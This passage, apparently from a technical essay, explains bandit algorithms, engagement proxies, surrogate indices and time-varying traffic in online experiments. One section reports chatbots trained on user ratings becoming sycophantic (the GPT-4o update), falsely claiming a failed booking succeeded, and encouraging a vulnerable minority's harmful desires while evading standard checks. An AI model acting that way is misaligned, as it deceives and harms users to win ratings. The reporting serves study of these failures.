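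A standard bandit picks the plain headline. It credits each click to the headline that received it, so the sensational headline gets no credit for the later clicks. A long-horizon learner adds up all the rewards that follow each choice, so it picks the sensational one. The bandit may still change people by accident, as with notification B, but it does not choose an arm because of the change.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that this protection can fail. They tested learners in a simple game with two actions. The first action gives up half a point now and adds one point at the next step, while the second does neither. A learner built to maximise only the present reward should never choose the first action, and ordinary learning algorithms almost never did.

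The researchers then added an outer loop to tune the learners. It trained several learners at once, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varied their settings. Learners that happened to invest scored higher when the loop compared them, so the loop kept and copied them. In large groups, investing became common, although each learner still optimized only its immediate reward.

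A learner closely resembling epsilon-greedy also kept investing in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. It tracked the value of each action and picked at random 10% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, the benefit of the last investment tended to arrive just as it invested again, and was counted towards the new investment. A platform can create the same pattern by keeping each person on one version, because any habits the version creates then count towards its own average.

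In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues assumed that people become more interested in topics they are shown, and use the service more or less depending on how much the top article interests them. They scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, but interests drifted further and the mix of users changed sooner. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built the possibility of drift into the simulation, their result is about when an algorithm will exploit it, not how much people really change.

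They also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own investments. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news simulation. On a live platform, the company's staff could act as the outer loop. If a team retunes its bandit every quarter and keeps the settings with the highest engagement, it may select for settings that change users, even though the bandit counts only the next click.

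### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Chatbots trained on user feedback have shown similar faults, although they are not bandits. A bandit can choose only from versions a team has supplied, whereas training changes the chatbot itself and can produce behaviour that nobody proposed.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to company statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the main reward signal. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

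*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because it did well in A/B tests. So fixed tests also failed to catch the problem. Splitting users equally between versions avoids some errors that a bandit makes, but it doesn't help when both methods rely on the same misleading outcome.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect by repeatedly training a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

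In another setting, users asked for support with harmful desires, such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly show this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it in the model trained on this mix of users.

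Williams and colleagues tried remedies that only partly worked. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking claims, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. The users were simulated, with weaknesses the researchers had built in. The result shows that training can find such weaknesses if users have them, but it doesn't estimate how many real users do.

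Meta's email trial falls between a chatbot and a plain bandit, because people's past responses helped to determine which new texts became arms.

### The case for engagement

Engagement can still be a useful measure. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, if the impulsive self has no influence and the content gets better, longer sessions mean happier users. Many product changes fit this case. For example, a page that loads properly or a search box that is easier to find should get more use because it is more useful.

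Google's advertising studies support both this view and the criticism. People who had seen better advertisements became more willing to click, and measures of quality predicted the change, so clicks did reflect value, but only after people had time to learn how good the advertisements were. Bing's preferred measure, sessions per user, is also a form of engagement. Both companies rejected a quick measure and kept a slower behavioural one. Their experience is evidence against counting the next click more than against learning from behaviour.

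Some fears about engagement also go beyond the evidence. Later research reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had suggested that recommendations led them there step by step. The same review describes a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political groups, but the experiment could not measure how ranking affects what people choose to publish.

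Asking people what they want also has problems. Few users answer surveys or press a button to see less of something, so platforms have far less of this data than data on clicks. The answers can also favour content that is bad for others, as when Twitter users preferred lists with fewer tweets from their opponents. A person's stated wish is better evidence of what they value than a click, but it doesn't fully measure what is good for them or for anyone else.

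Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who agreed to stay off social media became no less happy, and some became happier. This is hard to explain if time spent reliably measures value, since these people had been choosing to spend that time.

The dispute is therefore partly about what differs between the arms. More use probably means a better product when the versions differ in how quickly people can find something, but it may mean a worse one when they differ in how strongly they tempt people to continue, as autoplay settings and feed rankings can. A team can check by asking a random sample of users whether they want more of what they have just seen. By the standard sample-size formula, with one rating per person, detecting a gap as large as the one for Twitter's political tweets takes about 480 ratings of each version. Detecting the smaller overall difference of 0.06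 standard deviations would take about 4,400.

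## Learning from outcomes that take weeks to appear

A platform that wants users to stay for months can make that outcome the bandit's reward, but the bandit then gets no information for weeks. The platform can instead use a proxy, a quickly observed outcome that stands in for the slow one, at the risk of sending users to the wrong version.

The advertising company Perion came up against this problem when it tried display advertisements on its search homepage. Schamroth, Gat Kahlon and colleagues (2019), in *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments*, give the average revenue per user in two groups of just under 100,000 people:

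| Days of data | With advertisements | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $0.278 | $0.272 | +2.2% |
| 28 | $0.397 | $0.394 | +0.8% |
| 60 | $0.483 | $0.488 | −1.0% |
| 90 | $0.538 | $0.549 | −2.0% |

After two weeks, Perion declared the page with advertisements the winner and began to build it. It also kept the original users on their original pages, and the result later reversed. Schamroth and colleagues attribute this to people clicking on the advertisements at first but liking the page less and leaving sooner. They give no margin of error for the differences. A bandit rewarded with two-week revenue would have chosen the same page as Perion's staff.

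Waiting for the outcome can also lose users. Suppose 1,000 people join a platform each day, and version B keeps one percentage point more of them active after 60 days than version A. A bandit that waits for this outcome splits users equally for the first 60 days and loses about 300 active users. Using a same-day proxy avoids nearly all of that loss if the proxy ranks B higher. If it ranks A higher, the platform loses ten active users a day, or 3,650 in a year. Over a year, using the proxy therefore loses fewer users on average only if it picks the wrong version less than about one time in twelve.

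### The surrogate index

Several early outcomes usually predict a late one better than any single outcome does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them into one forecast:

surrogate index = expected long-run outcome, given a user's early outcomes and earlier characteristics

The method needs two sets of data. Records of past users contain both early and late outcomes, so they show how early outcomes relate to late ones. The experiment supplies the early outcomes of people who saw each version. The analyst uses the relationship found in the past records to forecast the late outcome for everyone in the experiment, then compares the average forecast for each version.

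Suppose a platform wants new users to be active on more of their first 90 days. In its records, each active day in the first week is associated with three more active days over the 90 days, and following another user is associated with four more. A new welcome screen adds 0.2 active days to the first week and raises the share of people who follow someone by five percentage points, so its forecast effect is 0.2 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.8 active days. A bandit can use each person's forecast as the reward after one week instead of waiting 90 days. *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* fills in missing late outcomes in a similar way to decide which people should receive an intervention.

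The forecast gives the true effect only under strong assumptions. Athey and colleagues require random assignment, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that among people with the same early outcomes and characteristics, the late outcome is unrelated to the version they saw, so its whole effect must run through the early outcomes. Comparability means that early and late outcomes have the same relationship in the experiment as in the older records.

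Clickbait can cause a forecast based on clicks to overestimate sales. If a shop's past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy, but a misleading advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the shop's website to the forecast should reduce the error, because people who were misled tend to leave quickly.

A hidden common cause creates a similar error. Keen users may both follow other people and stay longer, in which case following someone does little to make them stay. A welcome screen that pushes everyone to follow an account would then raise the forecast of active days without raising the actual number.

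Athey and colleagues derive the size of the error when surrogacy fails. With an equal split between two versions, it is the average over users of:

(effect that bypasses the early outcomes) × 4r(1 − r)

Here r is the probability that a user saw the new version, given their early outcomes. Most changes to a website shift early behaviour only slightly, so r stays close to 1/2 and the second factor is close to 1. The forecast then misses almost all of the bypassing effect. If the welcome screen also annoys people, so that they are later active for one day fewer, its true effect is about −0.2 days, but the forecast is still +0.8.

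Early outcomes are also harder to use as surrogates when a feature stays switched on, because people who use it every day keep reacting to it after those outcomes have been recorded. An analyst therefore has to estimate the combined effect of past and continuing exposure. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that earlier work mostly used surrogates for short interventions, such as a training course or a marketing campaign.

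Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of employment records. They set aside the late outcomes for Riverside, where 4,405 people had been offered the programme and 1,040 had not, and learned the relationship between early and late employment from 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme raised average employment in Riverside by 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters, but the benefit faded, and the average effect over the nine years was 6.4 points. The index estimated this nine-year effect at 6.1 points using six quarters of data, and at 1.1 points using only one.

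The comparability assumption failed a statistical test in this example, although the final estimate was close. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters of data were consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. The index's accuracy therefore depended on an assumption that the early data alone could not confirm.

### Spotify's impatient bandit

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people return to over 60 days, but nobody has listened to a new show for that long, and by the time the data are complete the show is no longer new. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a bandit that learns from each day of listening as it arrives. The bandit also tracks how uncertain its forecast still is, unlike a method that treats early outcomes as perfect substitutes for the late one.

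The basic data are traces. Each trace covers 60 days from when a person discovers a show, with a 1 for each day they listen to it and a 0 for each day they don't. The reward is the sum of the 60 entries. After ten days, only the first ten entries are available, so the bandit has to forecast the other fifty.

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper with the same main title, set out the model for these forecasts. Every show has an average trace, which gives the share of its listeners who are active on each day. The model treats a new show's average trace as a draw from a normal distribution fitted to older shows:

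average trace of a show ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

one listener's trace = average trace + noise, with noise ~ Normal(0, V)

The vector μ holds the typical activity on each day. The matrix Σ describes how activity varies between shows, including how strongly a high share of active listeners on day 10 predicts a high share on day 50. The matrix V describes how activity varies between listeners to the same show. A listener's zeros and ones are not normally distributed, but McDonald and colleagues argue that this does little harm because averages over many listeners are close to normal.

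When part of a trace arrives, the model revises its estimate for all 60 days:

new estimate = μ + Σ(all, seen) × [Σ(seen, seen) + V(seen, seen)]⁻¹ × (seen entries − their expected values)

The labels in brackets indicate whether the rows and columns cover all days or only the days seen so far. The last term is the difference between the new data and what was expected. The terms before it determine how much of that difference reflects the show rather than the individual listener, and what it implies for future days.

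As a simplified example, suppose the model uses only day 10, when 5% of listeners to a typical older show are active, with a standard deviation of two percentage points between shows. The average listener is active on three of the 60 days, with a standard deviation of one day between shows, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.8. Of a new show's first 100 listeners, nine are active on day 10. Under the model, about 46% of this four-point surplus reflects the show and the rest is chance. The forecast for the show therefore rises from 3 to 3.7 active days, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.84.

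If 900 of 10,000 listeners had been active, the forecast would have risen to 4.6 days, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Reducing the standard deviation below 0.6 requires data from after day 10, however many listeners there are.

The bandit chooses a show by applying Thompson sampling to these forecasts. For each user, it draws one possible average trace for every show, adds up each trace over the 60 days and recommends the show with the highest total.

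Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the expected loss per user on any given day. Apart from a small rounding term, it equals the limit for a bandit that waits for complete traces, multiplied by e^(−V), where V here is called the value of progressive feedback. In the normal model, this factor is the uncertainty about a show's average reward with partial traces divided by the uncertainty without them, calculated as if every earlier user had received that show. The factor is 0.6 in the day-10 example, with very many listeners and no complete traces, and would be 1 if early listening predicted nothing.

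### Simulated recommendations and a live test

Zhang and colleagues tried the bandit on real listening records from 2021 and 2022. They fitted the model to 200 shows and simulated recommendations for 200 later ones, drawing each simulated listener's trace at random from people who had discovered that show. All the bandits in the comparison used Thompson sampling, but with different information:

- The proxy bandit used only whether a listener returned on the day after discovering the show.
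- The waiting bandit used only complete 60-day traces.
- The progressive bandit updated its forecasts every day.
- An idealised bandit saw all 60 days at once.

The waiting bandit did about as badly as the proxy bandit until day 60, then improved. The proxy bandit kept losing reward at a steady rate because the show with the most next-day returns was not the best over 60 days. The progressive bandit lost far less than either and only slightly more than the idealised one.

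Most of the benefit depended on data from the older shows. When the researchers replaced the distribution fitted to those shows with an uninformative one, the progressive bandit did about as badly as the waiting bandit, because partial traces are of little use without information about how early listening relates to later listening.

In another simulation, a new show replaced the oldest of the catalogue's 60 shows every day. This time the waiting bandit never caught up, because each show left the catalogue at about the time its first complete traces arrived. Over 340 days, the progressive bandit had less than half the regret of either the waiting or the proxy bandit.

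Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test, involving hundreds of millions of users, on a shelf of podcasts that were new to each listener. Both groups saw shows ranked by the same formula:

score = chance of a discovery × expected active days after a discovery

A show that 10% of people try and then play on two days scores 0.2, while one that 6% try and play on five days scores 0.3. The control system estimated active days only from discoveries at least 60 days old and gave newer shows a standard value. The new system used partial traces and adjusted its forecasts to each listener's tastes. These are the changes per impression, meaning each time a recommendation appeared on someone's screen:

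| Outcome per impression | Recently released shows | Whole shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | up nearly 30% | down slightly |
| Active days over 60 days | up over 50% | up 7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | up over 50% | up over 10% |
| Return days over 60 days | up over 50% | up over 10% |

The new system got these results by recommending recent shows that people kept playing in place of ones they soon dropped. Impressions of recent releases rose by only 2.15%, and total impressions hardly changed. The outcomes include only listening that began with a click on the shelf, so they don't measure how much of that listening replaced other listening.

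The tested system did not explore deliberately. It ranked shows by their average forecasts instead of random draws, because exploration was not a priority for the team running the test. The result is therefore strong evidence for the reward model but not for the bandit, since the evidence for the bandit's advantage comes from the simulations. Listeners also found new shows through search and other parts of the app, and the model learned from those discoveries too. A platform where people see only what the algorithm shows them would have less such data and more need to explore.

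Spotify later used the method to recommend podcasts to all its users, although it does not use non-contextual bandits to run its experiments.

### Meta's fast and slow experiments

Spotify's model depends on records of many similar shows. A team tuning a ranking rule may have no such history and may be choosing among continuous settings, which DoorDash's platform handled poorly. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a way to learn the relationship between early and late results within the trial itself.

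Meta's feeds rank items by adding up several predictions, such as the chance of a comment or a video view, each multiplied by a weight. Every combination of weights is a possible arm. The usual method tests a batch of combinations, fits a model to the results and uses it to choose the next batch. In one test of a related system, the best of three arms on the first day was no longer the best a week later. If each batch has to run for weeks, a team rarely has time for more than two to four batches.

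Feng and colleagues run two experiments at the same time on separate groups of users. The slow one keeps a range of settings fixed for about two weeks. The fast one tries new settings every few days, choosing those with the best predicted long-run results. Data from both go into a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar settings produce similar outcomes. The model also estimates how closely short-run and long-run results are related, so data from the slow experiment correct the bias in the fast one.

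When there are many possible proxies, the team uses a second model:

long-run effect of a setting = correction + sum over proxies of (weight × effect on the proxy)

The model estimates the proxies' weights from the slow experiment and shrinks the weights of unhelpful proxies towards zero. If no proxy helps, it uses the long-run data alone. The correction also varies with the setting, so the model can allow for a proxy that overestimates the long-run outcome in one part of the range and underestimates it in another. The method therefore depends less on surrogacy than a fixed index does, but part of the traffic has to stay in the slow experiment.

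With four batches, the process takes as long as one slow experiment instead of four. Feng and colleagues report that the method cut the duration by more than 60% at Meta and led to over 30 major product launches a year. In four simulations based on Meta's systems, it clearly beat a method that ran only short experiments. The simulated effects moved smoothly towards their final values, which made them easier for a model to extrapolate.

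Some changes in user behaviour take longer than two weeks to measure. Changes in Google users' willingness to click on advertisements took about three months, so Meta's method would miss similar changes unless its slow experiment ran for at least that long.

### Combined rewards, guardrails and surveys

A simpler repair is to put a price on the slow harm and subtract it from the reward. In the earlier notification example, a subscriber who always receives A, the notification with fewer opt-outs, will click 50 more times on average, so a suitable reward is:

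reward = click − 50 × opt-out

The average is 0.05 − 50 × 0.001 = 0 for A and 0.06 − 50 × 0.005 = −0.19 for B, so the bandit now prefers A. The weight doesn't have to be accurate, since any value above 2.5 leads to the same choice. But the trial takes much longer if the weight is close to 2.5. The standard sample-size formula gives about 3,300 sends of each notification for a weight of 50, and about 20,000 for a weight of 5.

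Thompson sampling can keep one Beta posterior for each notification's click rate and another for its opt-out rate, then use the chosen weight to combine a draw from each. The main difficulty is agreeing on the weight beforehand, especially when the outcomes have no common unit, such as minutes of listening and number of complaints.

A guardrail metric requires only a limit. Feng and colleagues say that new users of Meta's system often forget to set the limits they need. For example, an engineer who maximises the quality of uploaded videos may choose a setting that sends every video at high quality even over poor connections, causing many uploads to fail. Meta's simulation of video playback combined a weight with a limit by subtracting a heavy penalty once stalling passed a threshold.

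Guardrails detect large harms much sooner than small ones. Detecting a rise in opt-outs from 0.1% to 0.12% takes about 430,000 sends of each version, roughly 150 times as many as detecting the rise to 0.5% in the notification example. Adding guardrails also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent guardrails, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless version has a 23% chance of setting off at least one. In a bandit, reserving a fixed share of traffic for the current version keeps the comparison usable, but it means some people still see that version after a better one has emerged.

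A team can also use survey answers as the reward, but low response rates make this slow. Detecting a difference as small as Twitter's overall one takes 4,400 ratings per version. If 2% of people answer, the team has to send 220,000 survey requests per version to get that many.

Survey answers can mislead if a version changes who responds. Suppose 80% of people are satisfied with version A and 70% with version B, but half of B's dissatisfied users leave before the question appears. Among those who remain, 82% are satisfied with B, so the bandit shows B more often. A team can reduce this bias by choosing whom to ask before showing the version and contacting those people even if they leave. Predicting everyone's answers from their behaviour provides more data, but the prediction is another proxy that needs checking.

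### Comparison groups that last for months

Perion discovered its mistake because it kept people in their original groups after announcing the result. Any platform can do the same by leaving a small random group on the old version when everyone else moves to the new one.

Suppose a platform has a million users, about 30% of whom are still active after three months, and wants to detect a difference of one percentage point in that share between an old version and a new one. By the standard formula, keeping about 17,000 users on the old version is enough, because the comparison group, everyone else, is so large. If the new version is one point better, keeping those 17,000 on the old one means about 170 fewer active users after three months. Staff also have to maintain both versions for that time and identify the same person across visits and devices.

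Such a group can be used to check the final decision, but its results come too late to guide a short bandit trial. Schamroth and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the first two weeks. For each group, they fit a line relating the logarithm of daily revenue to the logarithm of days elapsed. They extend the line to a year, add up the revenue, and repeat the process many times with randomly reshuffled errors. The share of repetitions in which one version earns more shows how strong the evidence is.

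They applied this method to 123 past experiments at Perion and compared the two-week decisions with the results after 60 days. The forecast led to the right decision in 119 cases, compared with 112 for an ordinary test on two weeks of data. Extrapolation works only if the early trend continues, but even without it, the two-week data were right 91% of the time. That error rate, about one in eleven, is close to the break-even rate in the example of waiting 60 days. The errors may matter less than that example implies if they occur mostly when the versions are nearly equal.

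### Checking a proxy against past experiments

A correlation across users between a proxy and the long-run outcome is weak evidence that the proxy is good. People who click more may also stay longer because they like the product, even if a version that gets more clicks doesn't make anyone stay longer. A team needs to know whether versions that raised the proxy in past experiments also raised the long-run outcome.

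To test a proxy, the team can apply it to the early data from old experiments with known long-run results and see which version it would have chosen. The long-run value lost through wrong choices matters more than their number. Chance can make a proxy look better than it is, because a group that happens to contain keen users will score well on both measures. Calculating the proxy from half of each group's users and the long-run outcome from the other half removes this shared error but makes each estimate noisier.

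Checking how often a proxy picks the wrong version takes more experiments than many teams have. If the proxy picks the right version in 20 out of 20 experiments, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 8% takes about 36 experiments without a mistake. In *A White Box Framework for Estimating Long-Term Experimental Impact via Short-Term Metrics*, Toh, Zheng and colleagues use both real experiments and pseudo-experiments to validate the link between short-term metrics and a long-term goal at the games platform Roblox.

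A single old experiment can also show what a proxy misses. Athey and colleagues predict each person's late outcome from the early outcomes, then test whether knowing the person's group improves the prediction. In the job-training data, the groups still differed by 5.2 percentage points after accounting for one quarter of early outcomes. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They propose a shared library recording which early outcomes have worked as proxies for which kinds of intervention.

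An imperfect proxy can still be useful. If true effects and proxy effects follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, choosing the best of fifty versions by the proxy captures, on average, 80% of the gain from choosing by the true outcome. But this assumes the new versions resemble the old ones. A proxy that worked for button colours may fail for notifications, and a bandit choosing among many AI-written texts may find one that attracts clicks in a way no past experiment tested.

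## Batches and changing behaviour in live traffic

Even with the right reward, a bandit can settle on the wrong arm because people's behaviour changes from day to day. The bandit also changes how it splits traffic over time, so one version can get most of the traffic on a slow weekend and look bad as a result.

### How the better button can look worse

Suppose button A converts 10% of weekday visitors and 5% of weekend visitors, while button B converts 12% and 6%. The platform already uses A, so it starts cautiously and shows B to only a tenth of its 10,000 weekday visitors. By Friday night B has the higher average, and Thompson sampling would send it about 97% of the next visitors. If B gets 90% of 10,000 weekend visitors, these are the expected results:

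| Period | A: sign-ups / showings | A's rate | B: sign-ups / showings | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 900 / 9,000 | 10% | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |
| Weekend | 50 / 1,000 | 5% | 540 / 9,000 | 6% |
| Both together | 950 / 10,000 | 9.5% | 660 / 10,000 | 6.6% |

B is better in each period but looks much worse overall, because most of its showings came at the weekend, when few people sign up. If each version had received half the showings in both periods, the overall rates would have been 7.5% for A and 9% for B. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), Simpson described it in 1951, half a century after Pearson and Yule noted similar effects, and the name dates from 1972.

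A misleading total affects only the final analysis in a fixed test, but in a bandit it also determines which version later visitors see. Standard Thompson sampling keeps one running total per arm, so on Monday it compares 9.5% with 6.6% and sends practically everyone to A. B's average then stays at 6.6% because hardly anyone sees B. A's average falls with each weekend, but only towards 7.5%, its true average over the two periods. Even then, no more than one visitor in several thousand would see B. The platform loses about 300 sign-ups a week, and more data collected this way does little to correct the mistake.

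### Amazon's live trials

*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in marketing tests at Amazon. In one case, a marketer uses Thompson sampling to test a new message, B, against the current message, A. After day 8, the algorithm sends most of the traffic to A. On day 14, a significance test finds no clear difference, partly because so few people have seen B. The marketer then looks at the daily figures and finds that B did better on most days.

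To see how much this matters in practice, Fiez and colleagues ran live trials that split traffic evenly between two groups with the same arms. In one group, Thompson sampling allocated traffic among the arms. In the other, an elimination algorithm gave the arms equal shares and dropped an arm only when the evidence against it was strong. The equal shares made the second group a fair check on the first.

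In one trial, the elimination algorithm dropped arm 1 after two weeks. By the end, Thompson sampling was sending arm 1 nearly all of its traffic. The daily results show how this happened:

- **Days 22–25:** Almost nobody in the Thompson group saw arm 1. All the arms did badly on these days, so the averages of the others fell while arm 1's stayed the same.
- **Days 26–30:** Arm 1 now looked relatively good and began to get more traffic. All the arms improved at the same time, and arm 1's average gained the most from this because it had the most new showings.
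- **After day 30:** Nearly everyone saw arm 1, so the averages of the other arms no longer reflected their improvement.

Towards the end of one trial, the elimination group earned more per visitor. In three of the seven live trials that Fiez and colleagues describe, Thompson sampling gave most of its traffic to the arm that came last in the comparison group. In two of those three, the arms performed similarly, so the mistake cost little. In a trial with only mild changes over time, Thompson sampling earned 2.45% more than the elimination algorithm.

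The seven trials were chosen from dozens because they were particularly interesting. They show that the failure happens on real traffic and how it develops, but not how often it happens in a typical bandit.

### Estimating what each arm would have earned

When rates change every day, "the best arm" needs a definition. Fiez and colleagues use cumulative gain, the total reward an arm would have earned if every visitor had seen it:

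cumulative gain = sum over days of (visitors that day) × (the arm's true rate that day)

A platform can estimate this total from the visitors who did see the arm, provided it recorded the probability of showing it:

estimate = sum over days of (the arm's rewards that day) / (probability of showing the arm that day)

For button A, the estimate is 900/0.9 + 50/0.1 = 1,500 sign-ups. For B, it is 120/0.1 + 540/0.9 = 1,800. Each estimate is the number of sign-ups there would have been if all 20,000 visitors had seen that button, and B is correctly ahead.

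This method is inverse-probability weighting, the same correction an analyst can apply to a Thompson sampling log. Here, each weekday sign-up from B counts ten times. Xiong, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits* that this works without any model of why behaviour changes. They list possible causes such as promotions, slower pages, competitors' actions and hourly shifts in the mix of users, many of which a platform cannot observe.

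The drawback is noise, which grows as the probabilities shrink. In the example, the estimated difference of 300 sign-ups has a standard deviation of about 137, compared with 81 for an equal split. If only 0.1% of weekday visitors had seen B, it would have had about ten showings and one or two sign-ups, each counting as 1,000. The weekday estimate for B could then only be a multiple of 1,000, when the true figure is 1,200. Applying the formula to data from an ordinary bandit therefore removes the bias but may leave an estimate too noisy to use.

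### Dropping arms instead of shifting traffic

Amazon's elimination algorithm keeps the probabilities from becoming small. It repeats three steps each day:

1. Show every remaining arm to an equal share of the visitors.
2. At the end of the day, estimate each arm's cumulative gain and put an interval around each difference, using a type of interval that stays valid under daily checking.
3. Drop any arm whose estimated gain is lower than another arm's by more than the interval allows.

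Each reward counts four times when four arms are left and twice when two are left. Because the remaining arms get equal daily shares, a bad day also affects all of them, which prevents the reversal in the button example. In one Amazon trial, the algorithm dropped two very weak arms after three days, and by the end nearly 90% of all traffic had gone to the two stronger ones.

Fiez and colleagues prove that the algorithm works under two assumptions. The first is that one arm has the highest total gain since the start of the trial on every day, though it can lose on some individual days. The second is that its lead per visitor eventually stays above some fixed amount. Under the first assumption, the algorithm keeps the best arm with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate the team has chosen, normally 10%. Under both assumptions, it also eventually drops all the other arms.

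The first assumption fails if an arm starts badly and later overtakes the rest. Suppose B converts 9% of visitors every day, while A converts 10% on weekdays and 5% at weekends. With equal traffic each day, B is better over the whole week, at 9% to A's 8.6%. But A leads on weekdays, so on a busy site the algorithm could drop B before its first weekend. A team can avoid this error by keeping every arm for the first full week.

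A more cautious rule that Fiez and colleagues tested never drops an arm. It ranks the arms by estimated cumulative gain and divides traffic among them in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With four arms, the shares are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, so an arm that improves late still gets enough traffic for the platform to notice. In a simulation based on a past Amazon experiment, this rule had nearly twice the regret of the elimination algorithm. One arm was best on every day of that experiment, so the extra caution had no benefit.

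In the same simulation, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, slightly below the elimination algorithm's. But the data it collected were almost never enough to establish which arm was best, while the elimination algorithm identified the best arm sooner than any other method. Xiong and colleagues note that if behaviour can change in any way at all, no method identifies the best of a set of separate arms more reliably than splitting traffic equally among them.

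### DoorDash's switch to treatment effects

DoorDash found the same fault when it compared its bandit with A/B tests running alongside it. Huang and Weinstein explain that when rewards fell, arms that were rarely shown afterwards kept averages based mostly on the earlier period. Poor arms therefore looked superior, and the bandit's recommendations disagreed with the A/B tests.

The fix was to compare each arm with a control arm within the same period, then combine the differences across periods. In the button example, B leads A by two percentage points on weekdays and by one at the weekend. Any weighted average of these two differences puts B ahead, however the traffic was split.

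The weights still affect the size of the estimate. If the true difference is the same every day, Fiez and colleagues show that the least noisy choice is roughly to weight each day in proportion to:

(showings of A × showings of B) / (showings of A + showings of B)

A day on which almost nobody saw one of the buttons then counts for little. Suppose that 1% of weekday visitors and half of weekend visitors saw B. The weekday difference gets less than 4% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.04 points with a standard deviation of 0.46, while the true average is 1.5 points. Inverse-probability weighting would be right on average, but its standard deviation would be about 1.8 points, so it would often favour the wrong button. The combined estimate is more useful for choosing between the buttons because it varies less, even though it is slightly too low.

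Huang and Weinstein say that the new estimates match the company's standards for experiments, but give no figures for the improvement.

### Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling

In *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling*, Kim (2026) develops a related method that doesn't need a separate control arm. It compares odds, meaning the chance of a sign-up divided by the chance of no sign-up. From weekdays to the weekend, the difference between A and B in percentage points halves, but the odds ratio, B's odds divided by A's, only falls from 1.23 to 1.21.

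The model splits each arm's rate into two parts:

ln(rate / (1 − rate)) = level of the current batch + effect of the arm

The level covers whatever affects all the arms together, such as a slow weekend. After each batch, the algorithm estimates the level and the effects from that batch's counts, using the posterior for the effects from earlier batches as the prior. It then averages over the possible levels and keeps only the posterior for the effects. As in ordinary Thompson sampling, draws from this posterior set the next batch's traffic shares.

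For the two buttons, the log odds ratio is 0.205 in the weekday data and 0.193 in the weekend data. Weighting each estimate by its information gives a combined value of about 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.085. B therefore has about a 99% chance of being better and gets about 99% of Monday's visitors. Standard Thompson sampling, using the same 20,000 visits, gives B almost none of Monday's visitors.

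The method relies on the odds ratios staying roughly constant while the level moves. Kim checked this in 71 experiments from the online fashion retailer ASOS, which provide 86 comparisons between a new version and a control. After subtracting the variation expected from chance, Kim found that the level moved more than the odds ratio in all 86 comparisons, typically about 25 times as much. Still, 49 of the 86 odds ratios varied by more than chance could easily explain.

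Fiez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Amazon's marketing tests, where daily rates varied a lot and the gaps between arms were steadier. But Haulk, Richardson and Soriano (2026), in *Testing for trends in online experiments*, report that changing gaps are common at a large video platform, and that the change over time is often roughly linear.

Kim then simulated ten arms over forty batches of 100,000 visitors, with a level that jumped at random between batches. In 7 of 20 runs, the usual Thompson sampling was giving the best arm less than half of the traffic by the end. This never happened with the odds-ratio method, which had about a fifth of the regret. When Kim kept the split equal, the size of the jumps did not affect how well the usual method's posteriors identified the best arm. The changing level therefore does harm only when the split is uneven.

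In simulated replays using rates estimated from the 71 ASOS experiments, the choice of method made very little difference to clicks. The two methods were within 0.1% of each other in 58 of the 71 replays. The odds-ratio method gained 1.7% in its best case and lost 0.2% in its worst. The arms in these experiments were nearly equal, so even a bandit that strongly favoured the worse arm lost few clicks. However, the usual method ended with less than half of the traffic on the better arm in 27 experiments, compared with 11 for the odds-ratio method, which matters if the team treats the arm with the most traffic as the winner.

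A sudden change to a page may have larger effects. An earlier study that Kim co-wrote covered 18 days of advertising traffic. Clicks fell sharply one day, and the next day the listings moved to the top of the screen. The odds-ratio method earned about 3.9% more expected clicks than the usual method, with most of the gain in the two days after the move. The study gives no margin of error for this figure.

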